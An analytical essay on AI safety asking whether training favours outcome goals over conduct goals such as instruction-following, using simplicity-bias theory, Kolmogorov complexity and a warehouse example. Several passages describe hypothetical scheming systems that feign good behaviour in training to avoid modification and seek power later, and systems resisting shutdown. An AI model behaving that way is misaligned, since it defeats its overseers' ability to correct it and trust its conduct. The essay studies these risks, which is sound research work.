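# Are goals about conduct as simple as goals about outcomes?

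## The claim that outcome goals are simpler

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, the simplicity argument is an attempt to predict what a system will aim at after training. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards rather than programming their aims directly, and many different aims could explain the good behaviour they then see. Proponents of the argument expect training to settle on an aim with a short description, and they think goals about the future state of the world have shorter descriptions than goals such as following a person's intentions or staying open to correction. If they are right, a company that trains a system to be obedient may end up with one that pursues outcomes and obeys only when doing so helps achieve them.

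An outcome goal ranks future states of the world, whatever actions bring them about. A conduct goal concerns how the system acts. Suppose a company trains an AI system to manage a warehouse. The system sends robots down the aisles, books lorries, answers customers and reports to a human manager, who is its operator: the person whose instructions and corrections it ought to accept. Training might leave it with any of these goals:

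- an outcome goal: as many parcels delivered as possible;
- an instruction-following goal: do what the operator asks, as the operator means it;
- a corrigible goal: accept and assist the operator's corrections, modifications and shutdowns;
- a norm: never give a customer a delivery date that the system expects to miss;
- a persona: act as a conscientious, experienced warehouse manager would.

All but the parcel goal are conduct goals. The two kinds are easy to confuse, because almost every conduct goal has an outcome goal that sounds like it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on how human-like the motivations of a safe AI system need to be, uses lying to illustrate the difference. An agent with a prohibition on lying checks whether its next action involves a lie, and refrains if it does, even when refraining will lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that minimises lies would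 tell the one now. In the warehouse, the norm rules out giving a false delivery date today even if doing so would prevent ten next week, while the aim "as few false dates as possible" would allow it.

Carlsmith treats instruction-following the same way. On his account, the system checks whether an action follows the instructions and does not try to maximise its instruction-following over time, so it complies even with an order that will lead to its own shutdown. A conduct goal can still involve a lot of planning for results. If the operator wants the backlog gone by Friday, following the instruction means working out how to clear it.

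### What a goal is in a trained system

A system of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that training adjusts gradually until the outputs score well. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and so acquires a world model (what it has learned about how the world works, including its concepts). Later training rewards particular kinds of behaviour. Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* lists roughly four objectives in current practice: predict the dataset, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, and solve hard problems.

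Both stages affect what the system ends up aiming at. Carlsmith points out that pretraining supplies concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early on, whereas natural selection could never have aimed early humans at "inclusive genetic fitness", a concept no human had until recently. He grants that a system can grasp a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks a concept is more likely to shape the system's later motivations if it is present early.

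The later stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever computations produced high-scoring behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that this pressure is strong but far from total, since many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up certain cheats that would have earned reward, having never tried them during training. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* also allows that the final goals may depend on a prior over goals left by pretraining.

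It is less clear what it means for such a network to have a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a pattern of computation that favours the actions it predicts will lead to some result X. They offer this definition as a way to forecast decisions, and they don't assume that the network contains a distinct part that represents a goal. Other researchers do look for such a part. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with probing for them in internal states.

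The simplicity argument compares the lengths of goals, so it works only if a goal can be separated from everything else the system has learned. In his earlier report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that this separation is always clean. A system that hides its real goal has to reason about when to hide it, and that reasoning may take up extra parameters outside the goal.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

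1. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training favours those with short descriptions.
2. Many different goals fit the training data equally well.
3. The shortest of these goals are outcome goals.
4. So training tends to yield systems with outcome goals.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, gave a well-known version of this claim. He argued that the simplest long-term goal is simpler than any goal that has to specify what the developers want, even if only by pointing to it. The separate counting argument depends on how many goals of a kind there are, and doesn't require any one of them to be simple.

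There is decent evidence that training favours short descriptions, at least in small networks. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image offered several clues: the shape of the digit, a colour that tended to go with the right answer, and a watermark that was highly informative but came in many patterns that the network would have to memorise. Their theory is that a network behaves like a learner that picks the solution p with the smallest value of

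L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits each example costs because the solution predicts imperfectly. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude shortcut wins. With more, accuracy pays for length. The networks did this: in one set-up they moved from colour to shape as the data grew, and in another from shape to watermarks. The dataset sizes at which they switched correlated with the predicted ones at 0.976.

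The formula also shows how much the argument depends on its second premise. A solution that is 200 bits longer than its rival but saves a hundredth of a bit per example overtakes it after 20,000 examples, a tiny number by the standards of current training. Length decides between two solutions regardless of the amount of data only if they predict equally well, because then the second term is the same for both.

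There are some reasons for caution in applying this to goals. Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) from how quickly a network learns the solution, which need not match how long the solution takes to describe in English. They also suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to learn by building in some of the structure beforehand. A pretrained system may therefore learn "what the operator means" much more easily than an untrained network would.

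Theoretical work supports the same conclusion about training in general. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that the standard practice of keeping a network's weights small overall creates a very strong bias towards functions that a short program can compute. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) accepts that training must break ties among models that fit the data perfectly, and in simple linear cases mathematicians can prove which model it picks. But the paper denies that there is any fact about which individual models are simple until someone fixes an encoding, since changing the encoding can make a short hypothesis long. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so is biased towards simplicity in some sense. Defenders of the first premise therefore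 claim very little unless they specify a measure of simplicity, and their argument also requires outcome goals to be shorter on that same measure.

Carlsmith also doubts that one common explanation of the bias toward simplicity applies well to goals. On this explanation, a learner that prefers simple patterns does well because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. But setting aside some views in moral philosophy, there is no true goal for a system's own goal to match. He finds it more convincing that a goal that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for earning reward.

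The premise that many goals fit equally well has better support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general result that training may produce it when the environment does not distinguish between goals.

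The warehouse could easily be ambiguous in this way. Perhaps the operator only ever asked the system to send out parcels, never stopped it mid-shift, and never left it with a late order and an anxious customer. Then all five goals lead to much the same actions and earn much the same reward. They lead to different actions when the operator halts deliveries for a safety inspection in the busiest week of the year.

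The company could add such halts to the training, which would catch a system that keeps going but not one that complies for now because good marks keep it in use and let it deliver more parcels later. This is called scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for a different goal. Mallen and Shlegeris expect competent systems with long-term aims to score about as well as possible for this reason. They also note that conduct goals can score lower than outcome goals. If the rewards are flawed and disobeying an instruction sometimes earns a higher reward, training pushes against the goal of following instructions.

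*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that a simple agent in a game of keys and chests may learn to collect keys for their own sake, but a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is less likely to learn such a crude goal. This seems a fair point against careless extrapolation from game-playing agents, but it leaves open what goal the more broadly trained system would learn when its training is ambiguous.

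### Why the answer matters

Many outcome goals make power useful. For the parcel goal, more lorries and more money help, and so does staying switched on, since a system delivers nothing once the operator shuts it down. Carlsmith ties the danger to goals that concern consequences and reach far enough ahead for gaining power to be worthwhile. "Clear the backlog by Friday" gives a system much less reason to acquire a second warehouse than "as many parcels as possible, for ever". He adds that even a system with a long-term goal may not seek power, because its aversion to certain actions, or to the consequences of failing, may outweigh what it stands to gain. But where a system has strong reason to seek power, good behaviour in training offers little reassurance. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead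 to radically different results in use, depending on the motivation behind it.

Most of the dispute is about whether the shortest goals are outcome goals. Outcome goals look shorter at first, because the parcel goal is a count of one kind of event, while the instruction-following goal involves a particular person, a request and what the person meant by it. The reply is that conduct goals may be just as short, because a system that has learned from human writing already has the concepts of a request and an intention, and may need very little extra to act on them. Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals than other systems, all else equal, but that the difference may be quite small once the system has a good world model. Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* makes the related argument that a company can aim for a system that does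 as it is told without first solving ethics.

Critics answer that conduct goals are more complex than the short phrases used to state them. If the goal is to follow an instruction "as the operator means it", someone has to settle what the operator means by "clear aisle four" when a colleague is still up a ladder there. A corrigible system must not manipulate the operator, but every report it writes affects what the operator decides, so a definition of "manipulate" has to separate acceptable influence from the rest. One commenter on Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* objects that "do what they say", once it includes "in a way that they would want", brings back the whole problem of learning human values. This objection is serious, but it also applies to outcome goals such as delivering parcels. An empty box might count as a parcel, and a box on the wrong doorstep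 might count as delivered. A comparison that counts the complexity of "means" in the instruction-following goal therefore also has to count the complexity of "delivered" in the parcel goal.

Whether a goal is short to state, whether training produces it, and whether it is safe are separate questions. "Do nothing" is about as short as a goal can be, but training would remove it at once because an idle warehouse earns no reward. The watermark patterns in the digit experiment took long descriptions, but the networks learned them once there was enough data. "Carry out the last instruction received" is short and close to what developers already train for, but Herd argues that it gives a capable system a reason to resist shutdown, since being switched off would stop it from finishing the job. So a finding that conduct goals are short would not show that training produces them, or that they are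 safe when it does.

Judging the claim therefore starts with choosing a measure of length and a language to measure in. The next step is to establish what the system already knows, so that each goal's length includes only what that goal adds. One can then write the goals out in full, starting with the parcel goal and continuing with instruction-following, corrigibility and rules of conduct, and check whether their key words need long definitions. Researchers can also measure personas and instruction-following directly in trained language models. The last step is to ask what any remaining difference in length would predict about training.

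## Choosing what to measure and in which language

The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity K(x) of a string of bits x as the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, counting any data the program reads. Ten thousand 1s in a row and the first million digits of pi both have low complexity, because short programs can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

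To measure a goal this way, we write it as a program. For the parcel goal, the program might take a description of the warehouse and its customers and return the number of parcels delivered. For the norm about delivery dates, it might take a proposed message and return "allowed" or "forbidden". The goal's complexity is the length of the shortest program that returns the correct outputs.

No program can compute K for every string. Researchers usually estimate it by compressing the string with a program such as gzip and measuring the result. Once the fixed length of the decompressor is added, this estimate can be too high but never too low. The same is true of goals written out by hand. If the best definition of "manipulate" that anyone has found takes two pages, the concept needs at most two pages, but a shorter definition may exist, and likewise for "delivered". Showing that one kind of goal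 must be long requires a lower bound on its length, which is much harder to establish than the upper bound we get by writing the goal out in full.

### Why the language matters

K also depends on the programming language. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, suppose we have the shortest Java program that prints x. If we put a Java-to-LISP translator, written in LISP, in front of it, we get a LISP program that prints x and is longer than the Java program only by the length of the translator. The same method works in the other direction, so c is roughly the length of the longer translator and doesn't depend on x. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls the measure universal because any universal computer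 gives roughly the same value.

Rough agreement between languages is good enough for long strings. If x has a complexity of a billion bits, a disagreement of a few thousand bits hardly matters. But Grünwald and Vitányi describe the theory as inherently asymptotic, meaning that it makes meaningful statements about strings of growing length, and they say that a statement such as "K(a) = b" about a single string isn't very meaningful. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that c can be arbitrarily large and can badly distort estimates for short strings. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that the theorem also doesn't show how quickly two languages come to agree as strings get longer. For a fixed string, the gap can be "literally anything" depending on the languages chosen, according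 to *Solomonoff induction*.

Suppose goal A is shorter than goal B by d bits in language U. Moving to language V can lengthen A by up to c bits and shorten B by up to c bits, so the theorem guarantees that A stays shorter only if d is greater than 2c. If both goals are a few hundred bits long, d is at most a few hundred. But c is the length of a translator between the languages, and a translator for a whole everyday language such as Python is usually far longer than that, so the theorem usually doesn't guarantee that A stays shorter.

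An example with invented figures shows how the choice of language can reverse which goal is simpler. A language called Count has a built-in command for counting objects of a given kind, and another called Obey has one for carrying out a person's request. Either goal takes 60 bits to specify once its command is available. Defining the missing command takes another 290 bits for carrying out a request in Count and 250 bits for counting objects in Obey.

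| Language | Parcel goal | Instruction-following goal | Shorter goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 60 bits | 350 bits | parcels, by 290 |
| Obey | 310 bits | 60 bits | instructions, by 250 |

The invariance theorem holds here with c = 290, since neither goal changes length by more than that. The ranking still flips.

Whether counting is more basic than obeying depends on the language used to describe them. Python has a command for counting and none for obeying because its vocabulary reflects what programmers have needed. It has no command for "parcel" or "delivered" either. In a language built from everyday English, "obey" would be one word. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that one could rig a language so that a favoured hypothesis has the code "0" and every rival is extremely long. They restrict their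 claims to "reasonable" languages and admit that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

Someone who thinks outcome goals are shorter than conduct goals could try to show that this holds in every language that people find reasonable. Otherwise they have to argue for one language. The most relevant one is the language a trained network in effect uses, which may not resemble Python.

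### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity and AI goals are often vague about which notion they use, and he separates three.

Rewriting simplicity, the notion Hubinger uses, is the length of the code that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a programming language. It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, so it depends on the choice of language in the same way. It also assumes that the network implements something more abstract than itself, because otherwise the code would just be a copy of the network.

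Parameter simplicity measures how many parameters (adjustable weights) the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers this notion because it needs no outside language and because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate. He leaves open how to count them, which is a serious gap because a single weight can contribute to many computations.

These two measures may differ on which of two goals is simpler. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* links them theoretically by relating the size of a network's weights to the length of a program, but it also cites a proof by Jacot (2025) that relates weight size to the size of a binary circuit. A loop that runs a million times can be written in one line of code, but it becomes an enormous circuit if every step is laid out. The two results may therefore imply different rankings of goals.

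Carlsmith calls the third notion trivial simplicity, which just means higher prior probability. In his example, a murder takes place in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" has a prior probability of about 50% and takes one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" has a much lower prior and takes more bits. If we call the first hypothesis simpler for this reason, then "simpler hypotheses are more likely" is true by definition.

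The argument that training will tend to produce outcome goals because they are simpler is circular if "simpler" just means that training is more likely to produce them. The argument needs a measure of simplicity that we can apply before knowing which goals are likely.

This mistake is easiest to make with sets of goals. Carlsmith observes that some people who call schemers' goals simple seem to mean that training needs less "work" to land somewhere in that set, just as leaving a gas spread through a box takes less work than squeezing it into one corner. In the warehouse, there might be thousands of goals of the form "as many of these as possible", covering parcels, pallets, labels and lorry journeys. Having so many might make training more likely to produce one of them, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to specify the parcel goal. That greater likelihood is the basis of the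 counting argument, which should be judged separately from claims about simplicity.

Carlsmith suspects that much of the talk of simplicity rests on an assumption he calls simplicity realism, that simplicity is an objective property which the various measures all track imperfectly. He grants that different measures often agree. They surely do for strings with obvious patterns, but that gives us little reason to expect them to agree about concepts like "obey" and "count".

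### The Levin bound

One theoretical result seems to offer the independent link that the argument needs. Pick a network's parameters at random, as developers do before training starts, and let P(f) be the probability that the resulting network computes the function f. The Levin bound, as Carlsmith summarises it, is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c depends on the network set-up but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that f can have. If training behaves roughly like sampling from this distribution until something fits the data, it will inherit the bias.

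Carlsmith worries that the bound is nearly empty, and its derivation shows why. Given any list of probabilities, one can design a code with short codewords for likely items and long codewords for unlikely ones. Bédard illustrates this with a race between eight horses. A horse with a 1/2 chance of winning gets a one-bit codeword, a horse with a 1/4 chance gets two bits, and the horses with a 1/64 chance get six. In general, an item of probability P needs about log₂(1/P) bits. One can describe a function f in the same way, using a fixed c bits to describe the network set-up and then adding the codeword for f. That gives K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, which is the Levin bound rearranged.

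This derivation isn't specific to neural networks. The same reasoning would make the favourite in a horse race count as simple, but nobody would say that it wins because it is simple. Carlsmith worries that being likely under the starting distribution is the same as being simple, because the distribution itself supplies the short code. He adds that Chris Mingard, who has studied the bound in neural networks, considers it non-trivial, though Carlsmith doesn't yet understand how.

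The worry seems right for goals, though perhaps too strong in general. Choosing a language fixes K(f) in advance, so if the network set-up has a short description, the bound does prevent any single function with a very long description from being likely. But c includes the whole description of the set-up, so when the functions' description lengths differ by a few hundred bits, c can easily be larger than the difference. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be extremely rare.

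### Evidence from small networks

Carlsmith finds the experimental results more substantive, because the experimenters use a measure of complexity that they chose without looking at the network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent example in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). They estimated each function's complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by using its repeated patterns.

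Mingard and colleagues then drew random parameters 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded which function each draw produced. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Earlier studies had found much the same, but they usually couldn't vary the strength of this preference for simple functions, so some other property of the networks might have explained why networks learn so well. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the preference by using one type of unit and drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution.

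The strength of the bias toward simple functions made a large difference to learning. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance. When the true function was simple, networks with the strong bias did well. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse, even though they still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. Both did badly when the true function was very complex. The strongly biased networks also tended to settle on functions simpler than the true one, and the simplicity argument predicts the same kind of behaviour for goals.

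The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while in the strongly biased networks the probability of each function roughly halves. These effects cancel, so before training the networks produced functions of low, middling and high complexity about equally often. A particular simple function is far more likely than a particular complex one, but simple functions as a group have no such advantage. The experiment therefore supports inferring likelihood from length much better when comparing one outcome goal with one conduct goal than when comparing the two groups.

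It is unclear how far this carries over to a system that runs a warehouse. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks on 1,000 pictures from one standard image set and 5,000 from another, but those problems were too big for the full calculation. All their networks started from random parameters, whereas a language model has been through pretraining before developers try to give it a goal. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training procedure adds to the initial simplicity bias. A table of 128 answers also contains nothing that corresponds to the difference between an outcome and a way of acting.

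*Solomonoff induction* raises a more basic objection to how people read the result. It accepts that these networks favour strings that a popular compression method can shorten, and calls this interesting and possibly significant. But it argues that there is little use in treating that bias as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. The network has one particular bias, and the practical question is which tasks it suits. Mingard and colleagues say that other complexity measures give similar results, which helps somewhat, but agreement on 128-bit strings is weak evidence that the measures would agree about goals.

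The wider literature mostly reports a bias towards simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a recurring finding that this bias is strong in common network designs, often before any training. But its strength and even its direction depend on the design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) surveys work in which researchers built networks with specialised units that favour complex functions instead. It also reports that transformers, the design behind today's language models, have such an extreme simplicity bias that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

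Those failures involve simple functions, and they are a reason to be cautious about measuring goals in lines of code. A sparse parity function, for example, returns 1 if an odd number of a few chosen inputs are 1. It can be written in a single line, but it is hard for networks to learn by gradual adjustment because it doesn't break down into simpler patterns they could learn first. A short goal might be hard to learn for the same reason, if behaving almost as it requires earned no reward.

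### Giving both goals the same planner

Even with a language settled, one can still get the comparison wrong by counting different things on the two sides. A policy is a complete rule for behaviour: it gives an action for every history of events so far. According to an old observation that AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, even that of a creature that just twitches. Armstrong and Mindermann give a construction that shows why. For a policy π, define

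U(h, a) = 1 if π chooses action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

A planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate score under U behaves exactly as π does. A program for U needs only π plus a few instructions to run it, compare its choice with a, and return 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. So K(U) ≤ K(π) + c, where c is a small constant that is the same for every policy. Conversely, the instruction "pick the action that U scores highest" turns a program for U into a program for π, and it also adds only a constant length.

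A warehouse system that stops whenever the operator tells it to is therefore maximising a utility function U that gives 1 for stopping when told. Its goal is still about conduct, because U scores actions rather than the states they lead to. Some norms can't be turned into a score on states at all. Writing the goal as U also leaves its length unchanged, because U is as long as π, so we can't judge how complex a goal is from the fact that it can be written as a utility function.

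The construction also shows that a goal has no definite length until someone chooses the planner. To study how to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann split the person into a planner and a reward function. Many splits fit the same behaviour. One puts all of the behaviour into the reward, as above. Another puts all of it into the planner, which ignores the reward, and sets the reward to zero everywhere. A third takes a sensible planner and reward and reverses both, so that the person is incompetently pursuing the opposite of what they seem to want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for short descriptions doesn't single out the sensible split, because the degenerate ones are among the shortest. In the warehouse example, anyone free to choose the planner can therefore make either goal seem to need almost no description.

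Hubinger avoids this problem in his simplified model. As Carlsmith describes it, Hubinger adds up the complexity of the world model, the planning procedure and the goal, and assumes that the first two are the same in every system, so only the goals differ. That is the right comparison for judging goals, even if real networks don't divide cleanly into these three parts.

Informal arguments often break this rule by comparing an outcome goal plus a planner with a conduct goal written as a table of actions. Suppose that 40 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the warehouse and that the system has eight possible actions. There are 2^40 states, about 1.1 trillion, and naming one of eight actions takes three bits, so a complete table of what an obedient system should do takes about 3.3 trillion bits. If a planner takes 50,000 bits and the parcel goal takes 300, the outcome-directed system takes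 50,300 bits in total. The conduct goal then seems to need more than 60 million times as many bits.

But the table lists behaviour, and a table of the parcel-maximising system's behaviour would be just as large. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, especially when the task needs planning. This is a good reason to describe a system by its goal and planner, and it applies equally when the goal is to follow instructions.

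A conduct goal can use the same planner. When the operator asks for aisle four to be clear by noon, the instruction-following system gives the planner that target and carries out the resulting plan. If the operator cancels the request, the system drops the plan. To follow the norm about delivery dates, it rejects any plan that includes promising a date it expects to miss. If the instruction-following goal takes 350 bits, the whole system takes 50,350 bits, compared with 50,300, and the gap has shrunk from 60 million to one to 50 bits.

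Conduct goals do need some extra code. A planner built for outcome goals may pass on only the final state for scoring, but scoring conduct requires the steps along the way. A fair comparison should count the code that passes on the whole plan. That code should be short, since the planner has already worked out the steps using information about how long lorries take, which aisles are blocked and how customers react to a late parcel. It needs that information for either kind of goal.

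## Counting only what a goal adds to what the system already knows

Whatever its goal, a system that can run the warehouse has to know what a parcel is, who the manager is and what people usually mean when they ask for things. A fair comparison therefore counts only the bits each goal adds to the world model.

Conditional description length measures this. K(g | w) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal g when the program can read the world model w for free. It relates to ordinary description length by a simple rule:

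K(w, g) ≈ K(w) + K(g | w).

The shortest description of a world model and a goal together is about as long as the shortest description of the world model, K(w), plus the shortest description of the goal given that world model, K(g | w). The error grows only with the logarithm of these lengths. If two systems have the same world model, K(w) is the same for both, so only K(g | w) can make one description much longer than the other.

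The ranking of the goals flipped between the invented languages Count and Obey because each goal was long in the language that lacked its command. Counting only what a goal adds removes this flip, because a world model learned from human writing contains both counting and carrying out requests. Each goal then takes 60 bits of its own, plus the bits needed to find the missing idea in the world model. People who disagree about which goals are simple mostly disagree about how many bits it takes to find that idea.

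### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger gives every system the same world model and planner, so he has only their objectives to compare. He also assumes that training has been thorough enough that any system with top marks fully understands what its developers want. He then compares three possible reasons why such a system behaves as they want.

One system has the right goal built in, so its objective spells out everything the developers want. Another's objective is in effect "find out what the developers want and do that", which points to something in its world model instead of spelling it out. The third is a schemer, with some unrelated long-term goal. Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus already wants what God wants, Martin Luther studies the text to find out what God wants of him, and Blaise Pascal just wants to stay out of hell. Hubinger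 calls the second system "corrigibly aligned", but the term doesn't imply that the system would accept being shut down.

The built-in goal has to include the full complexity of what the developers want. A pointer is simpler, but it has to be exact. Hubinger compares a system with a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a farmer. In the warehouse, "whatever arrives from the manager's tablet" works until someone borrows the tablet, and "whatever the person in the manager's office says" works until the manager goes on holiday. A system with a slightly wrong pointer keeps following it even after learning that the developers wanted something else.

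A schemer doesn't have this problem. If it learns that the tablet is in the wrong hands, it adapts, because obeying the wrong person would lower its score. Its objective can therefore be whatever long-term goal has the shortest description. As the developers' wishes get more complicated, that description stays the same length, while the descriptions of the other two objectives get longer. Hubinger concludes that the schemer has the shortest description once the training objective is complex enough. He doesn't estimate the gap, which he says could be 10 bits or 10,000, and he accepts that a schemer needs some extra computation each time it acts.

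The schemer's advantage comes from having a free choice of goal, since paperclips, stamps or gold coins would all do. A system that delivers parcels in training because it wants parcels delivered has no such choice, because its goal has to produce the right behaviour directly. So the argument makes it likely that the shortest of a very large set of goals is shorter than one particular goal outside that set, but it doesn't show that an outcome goal like delivering parcels is shorter than a conduct goal like following instructions.

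It also assumes that training can produce a long-term goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists this as the most uncertain step on the way to scheming, and notes that no known case of goal misgeneralisation had yet produced a long-term goal.

### Earlier and later versions

The three possibilities come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote. The paper uses an example to show why a schemer's goal can be almost anything. A robot on a three-by-three grid is supposed to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B. It has five runs, and the developers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. The same reasoning would apply if its goal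 were any other corner.

On description length, though, the 2019 paper gives the pointing system and the schemer the same advantage over a system with the goal built in. Both can learn parts of the training objective from their surroundings while they run, whereas the system with the built-in goal has to contain all of it from the start. The paper gives two other reasons for expecting a schemer rather than a pointing system. More of the possible goals lead to scheming, and a pointer is useful only once the system has a model of the objective to point at, by which time it may already be scheming.

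The paper also suggests using an objective's length in bits to measure how hard it is for training to reach. There are 2^n − 1 strings shorter than n bits, so the number of possible shorter rivals roughly doubles with each bit added to the intended objective. Developers would need training situations that rule out every shorter rival that behaves differently from the intended objective.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, explicitly measures a goal's "description complexity given a good world model". By that measure, the goal of predicting the next piece of text adds almost no complexity, because nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world. "Satisfy human preferences" remains complex, because even a pointer may need many bits to locate human preferences in the world model. Carlsmith says he is confused about why predicting text should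 be much simpler than seeking reward.

The 2023 paper adds that, whatever its goal, a system needs a "camera", a way of reading off from its world model the thing it cares about. A text predictor needs one that picks out the data it has to predict, and a paperclip maximiser needs one that counts paperclips. According to the paper, whether a predictor or a schemer is simpler will probably depend on which has the simpler camera. In the warehouse, the parcel goal needs a camera that recognises a delivery, just as the instruction-following goal needs one that recognises a request.

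### Working out the objective at run time

Readers of these arguments have objected that a system could hold the goal "learn what the objective is at run time, then follow it". It would then get the same benefit from its surroundings as a schemer, without scheming. One reply is that a system is unlikely to pick up such a goal early in training. That may be true, but the order in which a system learns things doesn't affect the length of the goal's description.

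A commenter on Hubinger's talk argued that a schemer has to represent what the developers want in order to play along. If that representation is in the world model, a well-behaved system can point to it too, so its objective should be about as short as the schemer's. Hubinger holds that the schemer's understanding needn't be in its weights. The schemer can work out what the developers want in its activations (the temporary values that a network computes as it runs), so the description of the network doesn't get longer.

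This seems to help the schemer less than it first appears. If a short question is enough for a capable system to work out what the developers want, then that question followed by "and do it" is a short conduct goal. The schemer's planner generates the question as a step towards its own goal, while the other system has to store it. This saves the schemer at most the length of the question and the instruction to act on the answer. A more serious difficulty is that the schemer only has to ask what will score well, which may differ from what the operator wants.

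Defenders of the argument can reply that the shortest world model might contain little more than the laws of physics, with the system deriving everything else when needed. That world model would have no separate entry for "operator", so the question would be long. But it would have no entry for "parcel" either, so a goal about parcels would also be long. Such a world model would instead make it easier to specify goals like Carlsmith's deliberately odd example, "maximize hydrogen".

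Even some people who expect training to produce schemers have ranked the lengths the other way round. All three systems have world models that contain a description of what the developers want. The system with the built-in goal adds a second copy of that description, the pointing system adds a pointer to it, and the schemer adds a goal of its own. If the schemer's goal developed from a rough early version of the training objective, it may well be longer than a pointer.

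### What it costs to point at a concept

Carlsmith first estimates the most parameters a schemer could save. A language model with around a trillion parameters seems able to represent a great many human concepts, including honesty and helpfulness. He assumes that at most 1% of its capacity, or ten billion parameters, goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Honesty would then take about a million parameters at most, so a goal that didn't require the concept would save no more than a millionth of the model. He considers this estimate conservative, since Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words, and dividing by that number would leave 20,000 parameters for each concept.

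The division is valid only if each concept has its own parameters. If concepts share parameters, honesty could involve more than a million of them, but removing it would free very few.

A schemer needs the concept anyway, because it has to pass for an honest system. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the system already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a system has both concepts, he sees no obvious reason why aiming at wabi-sabi should take many more parameters than aiming at pleasure.

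To show how it might, he imagines a database in which each concept has a numbered address. Suppose the database lists concepts in order of size. Pleasure takes 23 parameters and sits at address 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and sits at address 125,355. In binary, the first address takes 4 bits and the second takes 17, so a concept more than 400 times as large has an address only 13 bits longer. The database also needn't list concepts by size. It could just as well give the shortest addresses to the concepts the system uses most. Anyone arguing that complex concepts take many bits to aim at would have to explain why larger concepts would have longer addresses in a real network.

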